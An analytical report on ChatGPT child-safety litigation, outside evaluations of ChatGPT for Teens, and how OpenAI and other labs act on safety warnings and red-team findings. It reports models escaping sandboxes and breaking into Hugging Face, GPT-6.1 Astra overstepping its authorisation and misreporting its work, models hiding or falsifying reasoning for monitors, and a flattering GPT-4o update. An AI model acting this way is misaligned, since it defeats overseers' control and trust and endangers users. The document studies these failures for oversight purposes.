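No trial date or ruling on the merits appears to have been announced in the Raines' case. In February 2026, a California court ordered that 12 cases against OpenAI, including theirs, be coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to the order. The motion covered eight of the cases, including five wrongful death cases in which those who died were aged 16 to 48.

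It is unclear whether ChatGPT legally counts as a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and product liability law doesn't normally cover services. The Raines are also suing for negligence, and that claim should depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

In April 2026, a federal judge let a related suit go ahead over the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected because his family was also suing in state court, and that the judge decided only that both suits could continue, without making any finding about the chatbot's safety.

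The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't evidence of eight separate investigations. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

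Plaintiffs in these cases could use OpenAI's August 2025 statement to show that the company knew its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, which makes any later unqualified promise of safety look worse. OpenAI could use the same statement to show that it had told the public about this weakness.

### OpenAI's tests since August 2025

OpenAI has since built several tests that more closely resemble long, distressed conversations. In October 2025 it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares ChatGPT's default model from 15 August with an updated version from 3 October. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. It says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that the update produced 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. These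 figures are relative, so a reduction of 80% could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. For a user who sends hundreds of messages, the remaining rate matters more than the reduction.

The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, for OpenAI's next model, describes how the company builds the hard cases. They are typically very long conversations in which earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models, and the new model has to write the next reply. This is a clever way to test whether a model recovers after a conversation has gone wrong. It can't measure how often the new model would get into such a conversation by itself, because other models wrote the bad replies.

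OpenAI also measures live traffic, which gives an idea of how common such problems are among actual users. A red-team rate like Meta's 66.8% doesn't measure this.

Early in 2026, OpenAI said in its *Update on mental health-related work* that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, OpenAI introduced these tests before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, and they cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user keeps the conversation going, so the model has to respond to a history it helped produce, unlike in the prewritten conversations. However, OpenAI calls these simulated users adversarial, and a program that tries to provoke a failure may behave quite differently from a lonely teenager who doesn't want anything forbidden. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, also lists multi-turn tests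 under a separate heading.

OpenAI now also gives ChatGPT "safety summaries", notes meant to help it recognise a risk that only becomes clear over time. The company reports that with GPT-5.5 Instant, performance on safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If the 39% is a relative increase in the share of safe replies, that share was at most 72% beforehand. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about the user.

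Scores from different cards generally shouldn't be compared. OpenAI has replaced its test sets over time, so a lower score on the new set after 100% on the old one may only mean that the questions got harder. Even the same model's score on the same test can change, because when OpenAI reports on a new model, it takes older models' scores from their latest versions. It warns that these may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

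Comparisons within a single card are much more reliable, because OpenAI scores both models on the same conversations. For example, it found that GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Thinking. But tests built around older models' failures favour newer models. They can't include conversations that only the new model handles badly, because nobody has seen those failures yet. The true improvement is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the reported one.

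### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published an assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with researchers at Stanford. It also found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to a passage quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

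On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in the five weeks before the launch, then repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September, sending more than 4,000 prompts in total. In October it published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

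The mental health part used 390 different prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers then recorded what each reply contained.

| Content of the reply (201 prompts that called for a crisis resource) | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
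| Referred to a specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts in each period, the margin of error for a change is about nine points for hotline mentions and eight for replies with any resource. The fall in hotline mentions is probably real, but the three-point fall in replies with any resource could easily be chance. The rise in advice to tell an adult is just beyond its margin of about six points. Common Sense Media also warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new settings for teenagers may not be responsible for the differences.

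The averages hide large differences between subjects. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies named a hotline before the launch and 77% did afterwards, while the share with any resource stayed at 88%. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit disorder, where the psychiatrists thought none were necessary. Too many unnecessary referrals may teach teenagers to ignore them.

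The rating came from missed referrals. Common Sense Media required at least 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The organisation found that ChatGPT generally withheld self-harm methods and plans for restricting food, and consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. ChatGPT had also missed the threshold before the launch, so the rating isn't evidence that ChatGPT for Teens is worse than what it replaced.

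Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. A teenager who keeps starting new chats may therefore never get a reminder, however long they use ChatGPT. In another test, someone described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A frightened teenager could easily do the same without meaning to evade a safeguard, and ChatGPT would then have less information about their symptoms in later conversations.

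### The alerts that didn't arrive

The sharpest dispute is about alerts to parents. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. None of those parent accounts received an alert. The rest of the testing produced four alerts, all for accounts on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks. The organisation concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

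OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. A spokesperson told the L.A. Times (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have started and finished before the controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The company also thinks a technical problem may have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Employees review flagged content before OpenAI alerts a parent, and the company aims to do this within an hour.

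Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media stood by its findings. The organisation hasn't said how many accounts were in each group, which matters because the result is weaker evidence if few had been linked long enough. If only three had, missing all three would be compatible with a system that catches up to 63% of such conversations. With ten accounts, the upper limit would be 26%.

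OpenAI's explanation also weakens the theory about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for weeks, and at least the later ones were paid, while the accounts that produced no alerts were free. Any of these differences might explain the result. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day, and then compare some that have a history of sensitive conversations with others used only for homework.

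The three-hour delay is still a problem in itself. OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after Common Sense Media had shared a draft of the report. A parent who links an account because they are worried about their child that night would reasonably expect alerts to work right away.

The assessment was not fully independent. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on chatbots and children that bears Adam Raine's name, and used three of the law's requirements in the assessment. The institute that ran the tests gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, which makes a bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely. Common Sense Media didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. This matters for judgements about the quality of a reply, but hardly for whether a reply contains a hotline number.

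### "Safety Not Found"

A second group reported much worse results in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the group's report, *Safety Not Found*, in which researchers posed as children. They judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and 82% when they used simple techniques to get round its refusals. ChatGPT also failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

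The article credits *Fake Friend*, a study of ChatGPT, to the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The group is evidently CCDH, which tested ten chatbots on violent attacks in 2025, because *Fake Friend* is a CCDH study. CCDH's own page for a September 2026 event, *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026), uses the name Center for Countering Digital Hate, so "Harm" may be a new name or a mistake.

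The article doesn't give the number of replies, the scoring rules or any response from OpenAI, so it's hard to know how reliable the percentages are. In *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, CCDH had rated 53% of 1,200 replies to 60 harmful prompts as harmful. Its researchers also posed as 13-year-olds on three accounts, and ChatGPT produced a suicide plan within 65 minutes, according to *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. Unless the two reports used similar prompts and the same scoring, the difference between 53% and 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT improved.

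CCDH says that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's finding that it generally didn't. Rewording can't fully explain the difference, because CCDH got 41% without it, and some of Common Sense Media's testers also reworded questions that ChatGPT had refused. CCDH may have used a broader definition of harm. It was also testing whether ChatGPT kept OpenAI's promise to reduce emotional dependence, so the 41% might include replies whose only fault was being too friendly. Common Sense Media also found a lot of overly friendly language but scored it separately from dangerous advice.

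CCDH also has a stake in the subject. It says its earlier research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November over child safety. These problems affect the increase from 41% to 82% less than they affect either number alone, provided that CCDH used the same requests and scoring for both. If it did, simple rewording doubled the rate of harmful replies more than a year after OpenAI promised to strengthen its protections for teenagers.

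## Staff warnings and release decisions at OpenAI

The states suing OpenAI accuse it of rushing from one launch to the next with too little testing. Whether that's fair depends partly on what happens when someone at the company has doubts about a launch. Journalists and OpenAI have described five such cases between 2022 and 2026.

Only two of these cases closely concern refusals: Microsoft's early trial of GPT-4 in India and the tests before GPT-4o's launch. Both involved reviews of the dangerous help a model might give. The others concern a flattering model, poor monitoring of models under test, and a model that went beyond its instructions. These other cases are relevant because a red team's findings must reach the same executives, who weigh them against the same launch dates.

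### A trial in India that skipped the safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Late that year Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India, and the board hadn't reviewed the trial. Some of the answers came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March 2023.

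Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the trial in June 2024. He had heard that the safety board learned of it from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early GPT-4 and that the review had not taken place.

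OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse by chance, when an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had not mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

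Microsoft decided to start the trial, so nobody at OpenAI overruled a warning. The directors heard about the concern too late to prevent the trial, and only because an employee happened to speak to one of them. Toner's request for documents worked better because it is possible to check whether a written approval exists.

### One week of tests before GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI had a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, that set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early test of the policy. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to finish the framework's tests in time for a launch date company leaders had already chosen. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

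A member of the testing team told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been tight and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to the GPT-4o system card, more than 100 outside red teamers had worked on versions of the model from early March. The claim in the June 2026 lawsuits that testing was rushed may therefore be true of the framework's tests but not of all the testing.

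The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. People familiar with the project told the paper that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the system card, published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium", a level at which the framework permitted release. A slower test would probably not have stopped the launch, given that rating, but OpenAI couldn't have been confident of that in May if its staff hadn't had time to check their work.

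It's unclear whether any safety staff formally asked for a delay. The leaders may have rejected a warning, or they may have set a release date that left no time for one to emerge. A rule protecting people who object would help only in the first situation.

### The April 2025 update and its popularity with users

OpenAI published its own account of the next case. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. (Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update.)

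Part of the cause was that OpenAI had started training the model with a reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes this weakened another reward that had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the test and trial results, and later called this "the wrong call". It hasn't said who made the decision.

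OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged flattery. But the New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the report is correct, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal this fault because people tend to like flattery. A model that flatters more will get better ratings, so the ratings that OpenAI weighed above its testers' doubts were partly a result of the fault. OpenAI also had no test for flattery among those it used to decide on launches. The testers' unease was the only evidence of the problem, and it had no score attached.

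OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

### Emails about poorly monitored tests

Around early 2026, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times story carried by DT Next. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

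The Times saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the employees' accounts. The Times names Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, as making many of the day-to-day security decisions, but it doesn't identify the executives who replied. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

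That July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese article on OpenAI's safety measures. A review just before launch would therefore have come too late, if it happened at all. The tests were dangerous before any release, although the executives had defended the pace of testing by pointing to release dates.

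OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and allowed individual projects to resume after checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 7 August it said it would slow the development of a different model, Astra, until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

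OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, that the two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Toner, by then a former director, called the pause a positive sign, but Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom said that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

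Critics thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Its Preparedness Framework requires the strictest safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and some experts told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the Hugging Face breach might already have reached it. One of them acknowledged that the wording is open to dispute. The framework refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear whether the flaws used in the breach qualified. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the results. A company that both sets the threshold and decides when a model has crossed it can use such ambiguity to delay action.

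### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had intended to launch the model in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the grounds in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. In other words, it did things it didn't have permission to do and didn't always report its actions accurately. It was also less inclined than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

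The Wall Street Journal's account, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was blunter. It reported "higher levels of deception" than in GPT-6 Astra and said the company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal tests. The published statements don't give test scores or name the person who made the final decision, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether anyone argued for releasing it.

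This is the only one of the five cases in which a staff warning is known to have stopped a release. The circumstances made that easier. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a very capable model, although thezvi thought Anthropic's latest model now had the lead. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it didn't lose all its investment. And an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product. Altman presented the decision on television as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users.

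The case shows that poor results on tests of a model's behaviour can now block a launch. It leaves open whether OpenAI would hold back a model that users loved and only the safety staff disliked, which was the situation in April 2025.

OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

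### Reviews, safety cases and halt orders

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now moves a model from training to public use. A model goes through three stages and must pass a safety review before moving to the next one.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
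| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own training, filters and investigation of misuse |

Internal deployment is an important step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. The check most relevant to refusals comes before public release, when OpenAI uses automated attackers to retest how well its most advanced models resist misuse.

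Each review draws on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that change their approach after each response to provoke new failures. OpenAI accepts that no single method is enough, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and rare failures may not appear in ordinary use. The adaptive agents are more like GAO's investigators than a benchmark is, and OpenAI plans to make their findings a core part of its safety cases.

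A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. If a model failed 2% of the time in testing, a developer writing a safety case would have to explain why that rate is acceptable, which other safeguards would catch the failures, and what evidence supports each step. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, and acknowledged that it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

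Under the September guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Thezvi's outline of the guidelines also lists dissents, in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

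The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment. The vetoes therefore cover the start of a training run, and it's less clear who can veto a launch. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, "may" review decisions at each stage, but doesn't commit to having the group review them all.

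The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is above that group. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI reorganised the committee that September, without Altman as a member, and said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

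OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system the company uses to carry out halt orders. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output also stops.

### Which of the earlier failures would this have caught?

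The 2026 emails concerned monitoring. OpenAI has since tested its new monitors by replaying the records of the July breach that followed the emails. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The better monitoring that the two employees had asked for would probably have given OpenAI enough time to prevent the break-in.

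A replay may overstate how well the monitors work, because the engineers who built them knew what had happened in July. OpenAI's replay of GAO's requests on GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness. A live incident on 20 September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the incident began.

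In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It missed that deadline by well over an hour, unless it considered this alert less serious. The September guidelines would pause a run automatically only if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, so they wouldn't have paused this one, because somebody acknowledged the alert almost immediately. Being able to halt a run in 35 seconds helps little if people take two hours to order the halt. A stronger rule would stop the run after 30 minutes unless a named person decided to let it continue.

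OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and adding two independent barriers to internet access. But according to DT Next, a later review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed, so the monitors don't catch everything.

The new procedure might have helped with GPT-4o, but OpenAI already required pre-launch tests in 2024. The problem was that the launch date was fixed. A required review doesn't give reviewers more time unless they can delay the launch, and OpenAI hasn't promised a minimum testing period. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is evidence that OpenAI can now change its launch plans, at least when tests find a problem. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would do the same if testers said only that they needed another month.

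The flattering update would be a harder case because it had good scores. OpenAI would probably now test for flattery, so the same fault should be easier to catch. But a new fault that nobody tests for would again appear first as an expert's vague unease. A written dissent would at least record that unease and require someone to answer it, but OpenAI's guidelines provide for dissents about training runs, not product updates. For a ChatGPT update, the main protection is still the company's 2025 promise to take qualitative doubts seriously.

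The new procedure would probably not have prevented the Indian trial, because Microsoft ran that trial in its own product and Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. A safety review already existed in 2022, but Microsoft didn't submit the trial to it. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI would need a technical control, such as withholding a new model from a partner until the reviewers have approved it.

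### Dismissals, departures and OpenAI's replies

All of this depends on staff being willing to object. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published an open letter to the directors and the company's safety bodies, asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking up.

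OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it agreed with the researchers about monitoring. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without the evidence from that investigation. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who see three safety researchers lose their jobs may become more cautious about what they put in writing, whatever legal protection they have.

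David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, thinks rules are not enough. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is necessary, and that AI companies should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. The 2026 pauses and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision support that reply. Robinson's criticism is consistent with the email exchange earlier in the year, in which executives gave the release schedule as a reason to go ahead.

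Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its safeguards from inside the company, partly to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

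One of Apollo's conditions is that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public might therefore never learn the details of a problem that an employee reported to Apollo.

### Doubts about models still inside the companies

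In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The article is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These sources said the models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

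Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some who know what a release would involve fear that executives will put profit first.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but the article doesn't show what share of the two workforces agrees with them, and it contains no failure rates. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, OpenAI's own disclosures support part of the account. Its models escaped their test systems in July and September, and it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its actions.

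An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt. OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before Mills's article appeared.

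Some people at the companies favour keeping the most powerful models for internal use. That would prevent the public from misusing them, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this. Restricting models to employees would also make independent testing harder. GAO could test ChatGPT covertly because anyone can open an account, but the only outsiders who could test an internal model would be assessors the company lets in.

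## How Microsoft, Anthropic and Google record and publish red-team findings

Journalists supplied much of what the public knows about OpenAI's disputed launches. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google have published accounts of their own procedures, though some cover much more of what happens after a finding than others. Microsoft explains how its testers describe a failure, but not what happens after they hand it to the people who have to fix it. Anthropic names the executives who sign off, but only for catastrophic risks, so its rules don't cover a chatbot that replies badly to a suicidal teenager. Google describes a pre-launch review for models that reach certain capability levels.

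### How Microsoft's red team describes a failure

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the fields the team uses to describe its findings, and one of their examples is a chatbot talking to someone in distress.

| Field | What it records | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
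| System | The model or product under test | A chatbot |
| Actor | The person the tester imitates | A distressed user |
| Tactics and techniques | The general approach and the specific methods | Playing the part of the user |
| Procedure | The steps needed to repeat the test | Several multi-turn conversations in which the user mentions depression or self-harm |
| Weakness | What made the failure possible | Improper safety training |
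| Impact | The harm that could follow | Damage to the user's mental health |

The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it, and that most research overlooks the accidental cases. The procedure field records the kind of detail that Anthropic said it lacked after GAO's test.

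The weakness field is less helpful. In three of the paper's five case studies, it lists only insufficient or improper safety training, which gives an engineer little idea of what to change. There is also no field for the number of attempts, the number of failures, the date or the severity. In one case study, a model "usually" refused typed requests but "often" complied when the instructions came in an image. Someone deciding on a launch would want to know whether "often" meant 30% or 90%. The only count in the case studies comes from a test of gender bias, where testers sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times.

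The paper lists eight lessons from the team's work. Testers should start from what a product can do and where people will use it, because a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with fiction. They should try simple methods, since those are what real attackers mostly use, and treat red teaming and benchmarking as different jobs. They should use automation to test more widely but rely on people for judgement, especially in specialised fields such as medicine and weapons. The remaining three lessons are that harmful content is common but hard to measure, that language models add new security problems to the old ones, and that the work of securing AI systems is never complete.

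Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a goal from computer security: making an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. To tell whether a product meets that goal, a company needs to know how much time and skill each successful attack took, but the case studies don't include this information.

### Where Microsoft's account stops

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. The product teams are responsible for fixing them and have the resources to do so, while other teams run the benchmarks. This division helps because testers who don't have to repair a fault have less reason to play it down. But someone still has to combine the red team's findings with the benchmark scores and decide whether the product is ready, and the paper doesn't identify who.

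Only one of the five case studies includes a fix, and it was for an ordinary software flaw, an outdated component in a video-processing service. The fix replaced the component and isolated it from the network. Failed refusals are harder to repair, for reasons the paper gives. After finding a prompt that produces a harmful reply, testers may not know how likely it is to work again, why it worked or what similar prompts would do. People can also disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

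Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of testing and repair for such faults, and used this approach on its Phi-3 models. When Cisco later tested Phi-4, a newer Microsoft model, 54% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. This result shows why a product team shouldn't assume that a finished round of repairs has solved the problem. It doesn't show that the repairs were useless, because nobody has published the rate for a version without them, and Microsoft may have prepared Phi-4 differently from Phi-3.

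The paper also leaves out how many products launched with unresolved findings and whether the red team can delay a launch. Microsoft's 2022 trial of an early version of GPT-4 in India skipped the joint safety board, which shows that a company can have both a red team and a review board and still launch without using them.

### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic's public rules go much further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under the 2024 version, the company wrote separate reports on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. It now covers both in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

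Anthropic's experts draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier described a similar process, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, summarised its last step as the chief executive deciding "whatever he wants".

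Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after approval. They must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already create much of the danger. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can use that argument to excuse almost any release.

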